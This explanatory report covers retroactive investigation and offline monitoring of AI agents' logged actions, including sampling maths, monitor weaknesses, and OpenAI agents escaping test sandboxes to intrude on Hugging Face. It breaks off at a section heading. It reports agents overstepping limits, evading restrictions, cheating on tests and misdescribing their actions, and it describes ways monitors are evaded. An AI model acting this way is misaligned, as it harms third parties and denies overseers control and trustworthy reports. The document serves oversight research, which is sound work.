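# When and how to investigate the logged actions of AI agents after the fact

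## How an investigation of past agent actions begins

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as running commands or editing files, over many steps. A retroactive investigation examines what an agent has already done, using records kept by the company that ran it. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, treats these investigations as one of three parts of overseeing AI, along with auditing a model before release and monitoring it while it works.

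Investigating agents' past actions became pressing in 2026, after two disclosures. OpenAI conceded that early signals could have prompted a faster response to its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described break-ins that the company discovered only by searching its old test runs. AI control research, which plans for models that may work against their developers, treats reviewing actions afterward as a complement to blocking them beforehand. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's plan for its own agents, recommends keeping both.

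### What a run leaves behind

The main record of an agent run is its transcript, which holds the agent's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and their outputs. A tool call is an action the agent takes through software, such as a command or a web request. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it acts or answers. "Log" is a broader term for any stored record of events, including records that the agent's own software did not write. For example, a network gateway keeps its own list of connections, and an investigator who doubts a transcript can check it against that list.

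An agent's logs are worth reading even if it finished its task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that a test score shows what an agent achieved, but only the logs show how and why. For example, an agent that found the answer key gets the same passing grade as one that solved the problem. The paper's argument is about test scores, but it also applies to incidents with little change.

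A good record takes some planning. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the ways attackers can exploit AI agents, recommends storing the prompts, the documents an agent retrieved, the tool calls, and whether the system's rules allowed or refused each action. It also recommends synchronised clocks, so that an investigator can put events from different machines in order, and append-only storage that exposes any later tampering. For the arguments and results of tool calls, it suggests keeping hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of a text. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a surviving text is the original, but can't use it to recover a lost text.

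The chain of thought is the most revealing part of a transcript but also the least dependable. Anthropic cautions in its assessment of its own incidents that models do not always write out everything they are thinking. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that if a future model reasoned inside its internal state, without text, overseers would lose one of their strongest sources of evidence. But because investigators control an agent's memory, as Phuong and colleagues point out, they can do what investigators of people cannot: reproduce an incident, change one circumstance and see whether the agent behaves differently.

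Almost nobody reads most of these records. Anthropic covered roughly 481 million transcripts in one search of its files in 2026. Reading each for one minute would take a person about eight million hours, or some 4,000 working years. A minute would often be far too little, since the runs behind Anthropic's incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Even a small collection can be too much for people to read. METR, an outside research group, examined the Hugging Face case. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on only about 1,300 transcripts, but the investigators still had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

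People who read transcripts take shortcuts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading some in full, only the start and end of others, and perhaps five turns on either side of a moment of interest. *A proposal for a highly effective AI safety org*, published online, says people in AI labs "broadly don't have time" to read transcripts, so someone should pay about a hundred others to do it.

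Storage costs money too. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that if a bank used agents to sign up new clients, keeping and processing every reasoning step and tool call would become impractical. So companies record only some of what agents do, and they delete those logs after a time, called the retention period.

### Three ways an inquiry opens

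If nobody can read every log, a reader may come to a particular run by chance, because of a warning from inside the organisation, or because someone outside it sent a message.

An investigation can begin with a random sample of runs, which a reviewer reads whether or not anything looks wrong. The sampling rate is the share of runs sampled.

A trigger is an event or finding that starts an investigation. Inside an AI company, triggers usually come from a monitor, a program (most often another AI model) that reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones. Monitoring actions that agents have already carried out is called offline monitoring. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the usual process. The monitor flags a transcript, then a human reviewer judges whether the activity is concerning and decides how to respond.

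Many internal triggers don't require an AI model. *SoK* mentions a burst of destructive operations, unusual outbound traffic, and actions outside an agent's assigned role. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* suggests examining runs that hit errors or came close to their step limit. It also suggests examining suspicious successes, such as a run that succeeded in very few steps or an agent that solved the hard tasks but failed the easy ones. An outage or an employee who notices something odd can also trigger an investigation.

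Reviewers usually look for an innocent explanation for a flagged run, and they are usually right to, because most flagged runs are harmless. The danger is a cover explanation, which is an innocent account of a suspicious action that is plausible enough to end an inquiry, whether or not anyone meant it to deceive. For example, if an agent scans a network during a security exercise, a reviewer could attribute the scan to the exercise even if the agent was doing something else.

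Organizations commonly learn of a problem from outsiders. Too few cases involving AI agents are public to measure how often this happens with them, but there are figures for computer intrusions and fraud. Mandiant, a security firm that investigates intrusions, found that victims detected the breach themselves in 52% of its 2025 cases and heard of it from an external party in 34%, according to SecurityWeek. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of employees defrauding their employers. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of these frauds (Folsom Local News, *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag*, 2026), almost three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method (CFO Brew, *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*). Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors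 11% (Porte Brown, *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*), which means that customers and vendors exposed about one in seven of the frauds.

These figures are an imperfect guide for agents. They count only the frauds and intrusions that somebody eventually found, and the tips came largely from people who worked alongside the fraudster. An agent running overnight in a test environment has nobody working alongside it, which is a reason to expect fewer tips from insiders and to make it easy for outsiders to send theirs.

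The way an investigation begins also affects which method it uses. When it begins with an alert about one strange connection, the natural method is backward tracing, which starts from a suspicious event and follows the records back to what caused it. When it begins with news that another company's agents escaped from their test environment, the investigator knows only what kind of event to look for. The response is then a look-back sweep, which searches a whole body of old records for something nobody had searched for before.

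In either case, the detection lag, which is the time between an action and its discovery by someone who could respond, makes the investigation harder. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that intruders go unnoticed for a median of 14 days. Folsom Local News reports that the frauds typically go unnoticed for 12 months. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would still have the evidence of a typical intrusion when it was discovered, but would have lost the early records of a typical fraud.

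### How many runs to draw

Suppose that a fraction p of all runs is bad, and a reviewer draws n runs at random. Each draw misses the bad runs with probability 1 − p, so all n draws miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad run is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

That chance reaches 95% when (1 − p)^n falls to 0.05. For small p, this happens when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The reviewer therefore needs about 300 draws if one run in 100 is bad, and about 30,000 if one run in 10,000 is.

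This is the chance of *drawing* a bad run, which the reader must then recognise. A reader who recognises only half of the bad runs they draw has in effect halved p, and needs 60,000 draws for the same assurance.

The formula also works in reverse, but the result is easy to misread. A reviewer who reads 30,000 random runs and finds no bad ones can say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one run in 10,000 is bad. A company with a million runs on file could still have as many as 100 bad ones.

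The picture changes when a single incident spreads over many runs, for instance because several agents took part. The reviewer then needs to hit only one of them. If the incident spans k runs and the reviewer samples a share f of all runs, the chance of touching it is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

At a sampling rate of 2%, an incident confined to one run has a 2% chance of appearing in the sample, and one that spans 35 runs has a chance of about 51%. The table also includes rates of one in a thousand and one in ten. Srikumar and Nguyen cite one in a thousand as an example of the rate at which network security teams sample their records of internet traffic.

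| Sampling rate | Incident of 1 run | Incident of 35 runs | Incident of 150 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 14% |
| 2% | 2% | 51% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 97% | over 99.9% |

So a modest random sample is a decent way to catch incidents that span many runs, but it will probably miss one confined to a single run. Even a widespread incident can escape notice, however. Phuong and colleagues worry about agents that scatter the small steps of an attack across many runs, so that each looks innocuous by itself. A reviewer might read several of the transcripts involved and see nothing wrong in any of them.

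The same arithmetic applies to the plan for a hundred paid readers in *A proposal for a highly effective AI safety org*, which claims that reading transcripts could have detected every major incident so far. If each reader read 20 transcripts a day, the group would read about half a million a year, or roughly 0.1% of a collection as large as the one Anthropic searched. If they read only randomly chosen transcripts, the top row of the table applies, and the claim looks doubtful except for very large incidents. The claim is more plausible for the proposal's other version, in which readers see runs that a monitor has already selected.

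Phuong and colleagues base their monitoring targets on how much harm agents can do. While agents can do little harm, they think it is enough to monitor a small representative sample to learn what the agents are doing, and to investigate flagged behaviour within a week. As the potential for harm grows, they want monitoring to cover about 99% of agent activity and the delay to fall to 24 hours or less. People cannot read that much activity, so the work falls to automated monitors, which raise false alarms.

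### Why most alarms are false

Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. Its recall is the share of bad runs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless runs it flags. A monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% sounds excellent.

Now give it a million runs, ten of them bad. It flags nine of the ten. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless runs, which comes to about 1,000. The reviewer receives roughly 1,009 flagged transcripts, of which nine matter, so that a given flag has less than a 1% chance of being real. In general, with recall r and false positive rate q, the share of flags that are real is

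pr / (pr + (1 − p)q).

When p, the share of runs that are harmful, is tiny, most flagged runs are harmless. Halving the false positive rate would remove 500 false cases from the flagged runs, while perfect recall would add one real case.

People tend to overestimate how likely an alarm is to be genuine because they overlook how rare real incidents are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied the idea to computer security in 2000, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions. Each attempt leaves traces in about ten records, so grouping the records by tens gives 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine.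 At a rate of one in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be genuine.

Axelsson was more concerned with how people respond to alarms. He had no experiments from computer security, so he drew on research on the control rooms of power stations and paper mills. He concluded that most operators would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false, long before the rate reached 98%. A security officer in that position learns to ignore the alarms, including the correct ones. Axelsson's numbers were assumptions, chosen to be reasonable, but large changes to them don't alter the conclusion.

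The company that sets up the monitor therefore has to choose between missing more bad runs and reviewing more harmless ones. Suppose it tightens the threshold, so that recall drops to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.01%. The number of flagged transcripts falls from about 1,009 to about 106, which one person could read with some care in a couple of weeks. Six of those are bad runs, and the other four bad runs sit unflagged in the archive. Loosening the threshold would flag most of those four, along with thousands of harmless runs that somebody has to clear. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for security teams, where acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It looks for a solution in policies that include a waiting time. Waiting saves work if harmless cases resolve themselves,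 but every day of it adds to the detection lag.

### A cheap check, then a costly one

The more common solution is to check twice. The first check uses few resources and runs over everything with a loose threshold. The second, which is slower and uses more resources, examines only what the first flagged.

If a more careful reviewer then checks the 1,009 flagged transcripts, keeping 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the false ones, about eight real cases and ten false ones remain. A person can investigate eighteen cases properly, and will not stop trusting the flags when nearly half of them are real. Using the two checks in sequence also saves money. If the cheap check costs a cent per run and the careful one a dollar, carefully checking all million runs costs a million dollars, while running the cheap check on all of them and the careful one only on those it flags costs about $11,000.

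Anthropic worked this way in its search of 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2% of the total. Anthropic's own model, Claude, then reviewed those. Human staff could not have reviewed that many. Because a model can now do the second review, the first check can be much looser than was practical when Axelsson wrote. Srikumar and Nguyen report a similar gain in live filtering, where Anthropic cut the extra computation for one safeguard from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the risky part.

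Running two checks in sequence lowers recall, because the careful reviewer never sees the cases the first check missed and then misses a few more. In the example, each check catches 90% of the real cases that reach it, so together they catch 81%. That figure assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. If the same plausible sentence in a transcript misleads both, the second check will clear the runs that most needed it.

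For this reason, a company's figure for its monitor alone can overstate how well the whole process catches harmful actions. GovAI makes this criticism of Anthropic, which tests its monitors on synthetic attacks, meaning transcripts that its staff construct to contain harmful actions. Anthropic publishes how often the monitor flags these transcripts, but not how often they pass the later filters and reach a person. GovAI recommends that companies report that number too.

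### Measuring what the triggers miss

A company can easily find out how many of its flags are false, because somebody reads them, but finding out how many bad runs went unflagged is much harder. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares AI agents across many tests, used an AI tool to search its logs and then checked a sample of the flagged ones by hand. This is a sound way to measure precision, the share of flags that are real, but it can't show how many bad runs the tool missed, because nobody checked a sample of the unflagged logs.

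Other ways of measuring a monitor's recall also have limits. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI replies that an outsider can learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases. Synthetic attacks are a more demanding test, but they measure recall only for the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to construct, and only to the extent that the imitation resembles real misbehaviour.

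A random sample of the unflagged runs does not depend on what the monitor's designers expected or what employees happened to see. If a reviewer reads 1,000 unflagged runs and finds two bad ones, the natural estimate is that 0.2% of all unflagged runs are bad, or about 2,000 in a million. Adding more triggers can't produce this estimate, because each trigger selects runs by some rule, and the unflagged runs are the ones that no trigger selected.

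A small sample is enough for a rough estimate of how often a fairly common behaviour occurs. When METR wanted to know how many agents in the Hugging Face case had been working on assignments that began with one coordinating agent, it drew 30 runs at random and found nine such cases. The true share could lie anywhere between about 15% and 50%, but that range rules out the possibility that only one agent had such an assignment, or that all of them did.

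The estimate is much less precise for rare behaviour. In the example with ten bad runs in a million, the monitor missed one. A reviewer who read 30,000 of the unflagged runs would almost certainly find nothing, and could conclude only that the monitor had missed fewer than about 100. Since the monitor caught nine, its recall could be 90% or as low as 8%. To do better, the reviewer can sample more heavily from the runs where a miss would be most serious, such as those with access to sensitive systems, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The reviewer will then learn less about low-risk agents, such as those that summarise meeting notes, but most companies could accept that.

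## Routine review of agent transcripts at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic use agents to write code and run experiments, then search the transcripts for signs of misbehaviour. GovAI knows of no other company that has published information about its offline monitoring. OpenAI tries to monitor all of its internal coding work, while Anthropic samples many kinds of internal work, at rates that vary widely by kind.

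### How OpenAI reviews a run

OpenAI says it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Most of the rest comes from custom or local set-ups that the system doesn't reach. When OpenAI described the system in 2026, the main monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most capable models. The monitor reads everything the agent saw and did, including the agent's chain of thought. The more serious cases go to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

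OpenAI reserves the highest severity level for rare cases such as coherent scheming, in which an agent pursues hidden aims of its own in an organised way. In five months and tens of millions of coding runs, no real run triggered that level, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 runs triggered moderate-severity alerts, or about 46 a week, which is few enough for people to read carefully. Many of these alerts came from staff deliberately trying to provoke misbehaviour. The alerts went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams.

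The monitor caught agents disguising commands, calling other versions of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI found no real case of sabotage or scheming. It concluded that its agents worked around restrictions too readily to finish what a user had asked for.

That conclusion depends on interpreting individual runs, which can be difficult. In one run that OpenAI published, an automated loop kept asking an agent for the time. After hundreds of requests, the agent began to reply with instructions, including one to delete the files that hold a user's login keys. OpenAI put this down to extreme confusion. Some outside readers thought the agent had worked out that it was talking to a simple program and was trying to make it stop. One reply was that deleting the keys probably wouldn't stop the loop, and another was that it might if the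 requests were arriving over a remote connection. Rerunning the scenario with a different kind of user might settle the matter, though rereading the transcript won't. A merely confused agent should behave in much the same way whoever is asking.

Readers also worried that OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor itself, because a model working against the company might not report its own copies. OpenAI's staff agree that this is a risk, and say they run several monitors, including older models, over each transcript. They still prefer to rely mainly on the most capable models, partly because the misbehaviour they see is mostly a fixation on completing tasks. That argument is somewhat circular, because much of the evidence about the kind of misbehaviour that occurs comes from the monitors.

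### How Anthropic reviews a run

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists several ways of noticing misbehaviour inside the company, including automated offline monitoring of its coding agent Claude Code, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring, and staff who see something odd during ordinary work. Its August 2026 risk report describes the offline monitoring in more detail. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, two monitors read the company's internal traffic. One runs on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model and reads only the response that an agent's model wrote. The other runs on Opus 4.8 and also reads the prompt, which normally contains the instructions and the run so far.

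| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Response only | All |
| Responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Tool calls with a significant impact, from common coding agents | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
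| Everything else | Prompt and response | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A monitor that reads only the agent's response can detect the agent writing about how to hide something, but it often can't determine whether the user asked for a deletion the agent is carrying out, because that request is in the prompt.

The fuller monitor covers more text than the table's 25% suggests. ai.rud.is reports that it reads roughly half of all the text from common agent software, probably because each sampled call includes the earlier part of the run. Sampling by call also gives long runs more chances of selection. If Anthropic samples each call independently at a rate of 0.2%, a run of 100 calls has an 18% chance of being sampled at least once, and a run of 1,000 calls has about an 86% chance. But only a call sampled at or after a harmful action can reveal it, so a harmful action near the end of a long run is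 much less likely to be found than one near the start.

The monitor's instructions determine what it should flag. Under a published instruction similar to Anthropic's, the monitor looks for actions that violate the user's intent, weaken security, sabotage work, deceive someone or undermine oversight. The instruction also lists legitimate activities that the monitor should not flag. This list is necessary to limit false alarms, but the monitor may miss a harmful action that resembles something on it.

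Another automated stage removes false positives and passes about 50 runs a week to researchers who specialise in AI control. That is close to OpenAI's 46, although the two companies monitor different traffic in different ways. The similarity may be a coincidence, or it may reflect how many cases a small team can read. If team capacity is the reason, the number of cases reviewed might not rise even if misbehaviour did.

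A person who reviews a flag may wrongly dismiss it. Anthropic also uses automated monitors to look for flaws in its training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and each flag needed a human decision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and that flawed environments stayed in use too long. Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

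The reviewers may have grown used to false alarms, a risk Axelsson warned about. A company could measure the effect by having a second person recheck a random sample of dismissed flags without seeing the first decision. This would take little time when only 50 cases a week reach a person.

### Runs that the monitors did not cover

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened in runs that the companies barely monitored. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since moved to close this gap. The 99.9% figure applied to internal coding traffic, but a reader could easily have thought it applied to all of OpenAI's agents.

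Anthropic had a similar weakness. It monitored some high-risk evaluations, sometimes while they ran, but for most it only did automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. The cybersecurity incidents that led it to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all occurred in traffic it sampled at 0.2%, according to ai.rud.is. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most other kinds of internal work by its most advanced agents.

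In February and March 2026, an employee of METR, an outside organization, spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitoring missed all internal agent traffic outside Claude Code and every call made by subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. Basic attempts to manipulate the monitors succeeded reliably, even when the monitors' instructions warned of the attack. Anthropic has fixed some of these vulnerabilities. In its August report, the company acknowledges that coverage remains incomplete and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but it describes those ways only in an unredacted version.

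An incident at Anthropic shows how a gap in monitoring coverage can limit an investigation. An employee whose use of AI the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster. Anthropic learned of the agents from the deletion. It believes that the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. That is quite likely, but the company admits that it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record to check.

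Another failure left a similar gap in the evidence, this time about people rather than agents. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological content were off for the contractors who give feedback on its models. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the company from logging what they would have flagged, so nothing reached review. During this period, about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic later used a model to check the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

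It could do this only because it still had transcripts, which it lacked for the deleted jobs. A monitor that is switched off raises no alarms, so from the outside it looks the same as a working monitor that has detected no problems. Records from another system could reveal the difference. For example, a company could compare the computing time its agents used with the computing time of the runs its monitors read, and investigate any large discrepancy.

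### What tests with synthetic attacks can establish

Where the monitors do run, the companies' published tests give little indication of how much harmful behaviour they would catch. Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80%, according to Charnock and colleagues, but GovAI objects that this leaves out the later stages. If the monitor flags 80% of attacks, the later filters keep 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks they read, only about half of all attacks lead to any response. The last two figures are hypothetical because Anthropic hasn't published real ones. Anthropic may not know the overall figure either. It says that it has not extensively evaluated the stages in which a model summarises flagged runs and people review them, and that it sometimes updates its filters without measuring how many real cases they now discard.

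OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employee reports has a different weakness, which is that it leaves out cases employees didn't notice. Suppose employees reported 20 blatant cases and missed 200 subtler ones. A monitor that flagged all 20 blatant cases and 20 of the subtle ones would have caught everything employees reported, as OpenAI says its monitor did, but its recall would be 18% (40 of 220). OpenAI says the monitor also found cases that employees had missed, which is encouraging, but knowing how many it found isn't enough to work out how many remain.

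GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report the share of model outputs that they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review;
3. report the share of those that the reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make synthetic attacks resemble the attacks that a real agent might carry out.

Anthropic's published sampling rates cover much of the first of these. OpenAI's 30-minute figure is relevant to the fourth, but it measures only how quickly a serious case reaches a reviewer after the system has caught it. If the monitor missed an attack and an employee discovered it a month later, the detection lag would be a month.

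The fifth recommendation is the hardest to satisfy, and the figures in the second and third mean little without it. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI had previously used in production. They kept the tasks the same and varied only how they produced the attack transcripts. The monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method. With only the basic methods from earlier research, they would have measured a miss rate of 0.5% or less and might have concluded that the monitor was robust. Their attempts to improve on these methods had little success for several weeks.

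Neither end of the range measures real misbehaviour, so the 23% is not necessarily a safe figure. A test can be too easy because a model with secret instructions to misbehave sometimes reveals them, for instance by reasoning about a "side task" that appears nowhere in the instructions the monitor can see. An attack that researchers have refined at length may be harder to spot than anything a real agent would do, and a real agent may do something that no researcher thought of. Griffin and colleagues therefore want companies to explain why their test attacks are informative about real ones, though they consider how to do this convincingly an open problem.

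A company could instead stage a situation that gives its agent an opportunity to misbehave, so that any misbehaviour in the transcripts is the agent's own. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which Taylor and colleagues call evaluation gaming. The experts they consulted disagree about whether misbehaviour in staged situations is meaningful evidence. Real incidents avoid this problem, so companies have good reason to keep the transcripts and run each new monitor over them. However, these transcripts are a biased sample because they include only the incidents that somebody found.

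### Why long transcripts are harder to monitor

Test attacks can also mislead if their transcripts are too short. Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while tests for monitors rarely go beyond 100,000. In May 2026, researchers on Anthropic's fellowship programme measured the effect of length by taking transcripts in which an agent maliciously disabled a firewall and adding 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work to the start, about as much text as *War and Peace*. Three leading models of the time, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, missed the malicious actions between 2 and 30 times more often than in the original transcripts.

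The researchers gave the models an instruction similar to the one Anthropic uses, and adjusted it for each model until the model flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts. They did not measure the false positive rate more precisely, so their comparisons between short and long transcripts are more reliable than those between models.

The position of the harmful action also mattered, and monitors did worst when it was in the middle of the transcript. With 500,000 tokens of harmless work before the attack and 100,000 after it, a monitor that didn't reason before answering caught only 5% of attacks. Opus 4.6 did much better when it could reason first. In another version of the test, the researchers added a single blatantly harmful action, such as sending a user's data to an outside address, to a real coding transcript. None of the three models caught every case in the longest transcripts.

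Monitors did better when they checked a run at several points, because one of the checks then came sooner after the harmful action. Anthropic's sampling already does something like this. If it draws a quarter of the significant tool calls, the next draw comes on average about four such calls after a harmful one, so the action is still near the end of what the monitor reads. At 0.2%, the average wait is 500 calls. Reminding the monitor after every tool call to look for harmful actions helped with blatant attacks but not with subtle ones. The researchers also trained an older model, GPT-4.1, on examples of hidden attacks. It improved greatly on tests that closely resembled the examples, but not reliably on the firewall transcripts.

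*Paranoid Monitors*, a paper on the same problem, reports that standard monitors in a simulated bank-transfer task gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones once the transcripts exceeded 30,000 tokens. This is worse than missing some attacks, because reviewers with limited time usually start with the highest scores and would have done better here by choosing runs at random.

These results matter most for retroactive investigation, because runs that end in serious incidents can be very long. A company that tests its monitor only on short transcripts will probably overestimate how well the monitor would have detected such an incident. It can get a better estimate with little extra work by inserting its existing synthetic attacks into long transcripts of real work and testing the monitor again.

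### How the UK AI Security Institute estimated its monitor's misses

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated how often its AI monitor missed cheating in its cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, and the rules limit what it may attack. The institute counts a shortcut as cheating if it is out of scope or against the rules. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the monitor reads each run and labels both the run and its individual actions. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives. They then ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, and used the ones it missed to estimate its false negative rate.

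This is a stronger test than OpenAI's comparison with employee reports. The institute's staff read transcripts to find cheating, so they probably found subtler cases than employees who noticed something during other work. But the examples would not include any kind of cheating that people don't recognise, so the estimate would not reflect it. The institute therefore treats its counts as lower bounds. Even so, every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, and more capable models were not consistently better or worse.

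UK AISI also tested whether an investigator could find out what a model had done by asking it. Models did not consistently admit to their actions, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but said that the rules allowed it. UK AISI thinks that some of these answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding. But a model could also use this explanation to cover for breaking the rules, so a reviewer has to check it against the written rules of the task.

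The chain of thought was also an unreliable guide, since models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing. Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that the monitor labelled as cheating. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

One case came to light through an ordinary security alert. Someone had set up a task incorrectly, so no model could solve it. The model under test kept looking for another way, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt did no damage, and the institute has since tightened its security. Such alerts don't depend on a monitor's judgement about a transcript, so they are a useful check on what the monitor misses.

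### How review may become harder

Monitors depend heavily on agents' written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR study in which access to that reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. On those figures, a company that lost access would miss more than twice as many attacks.

Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities about whether such evidence will last. They conclude that oversight now relies on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them. They identify more than twenty ways this could happen, though they are less sure about any particular one.

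Some of the changes that make written reasoning worse evidence have already begun. OpenAI's Astra model is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes when it does reason. At Anthropic, a technical error meant that in 8% of training episodes the model's reward depended partly on its private reasoning. That kind of training can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the scorer.

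If the reasoning became uninformative, monitors would have to judge agents by their actions. Taylor and colleagues regard this as a minimum level of oversight that works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Disabling a firewall without permission is usually incriminating, but choosing a slightly worse design for a safety experiment is not, because a well-meaning agent could easily do the same.

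Changes in how agents remember things could also make incidents harder to investigate. Today's agents keep notes and message each other in text, which a company can store and read years later. Future agents might store memories as lists of numbers that people can't read, or keep learning between tasks through changes to the model itself. An investigator could then have every command an agent ran and still not know what it remembered when it ran them. To reproduce the incident, the company would also need a copy of the agent's memory, or of the altered model, from the time of the incident.

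Researchers are working on substitutes that examine a model's internal activity directly. Developers have started using simple versions in some products, but Taylor and colleagues judge the more advanced ones too immature for most safety-critical uses. Another approach is to train models to admit what they have done. Many of the experts thought this could become central to oversight with enough work, though they disagreed about whether a model that learned to confess in training would also do so in real use.

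## OpenAI's warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. But the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, an internal OpenAI server that supplied software packages. Agents left messages for one another on this server and used flaws in it to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of this.

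OpenAI realised on July 20 that its own agents were responsible for the intrusion. Its staff had already seen this kind of behaviour in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, and each time the work continued or soon resumed. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26. METR did not check the report's account of these warnings. It studied the agents' actions, almost entirely from July 7 onward, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside its scope.

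### The first sighting, in late May

The message board began because agents were given tasks they couldn't complete. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't get, so it left a note on the Artifactory server asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all the same login. By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server.

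Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission. OpenAI hasn't said which team this was, what it concluded, or whether it looked for other cases. The leaders who handled a July security incident on the same server did not know about the message board.

Searching old records would have been worthwhile even on May 26, when the notes on Artifactory were already two weeks old. That same day, agents in an unrelated training or evaluation job used six Hugging Face logins that the account owners had accidentally exposed, and set up a relay there that let them reach other websites. OpenAI has found no evidence that this contributed to the July intrusion, but its own record of web traffic would have shown agents using strangers' logins on Hugging Face more than six weeks before agents broke into it.

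*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, dates the start of the persistent model's training to June 11. OpenAI therefore had about two weeks to remove the message board before that training began. It did not, and the model trained with both the board and the route to the internet available.

### The port sweep of June 27

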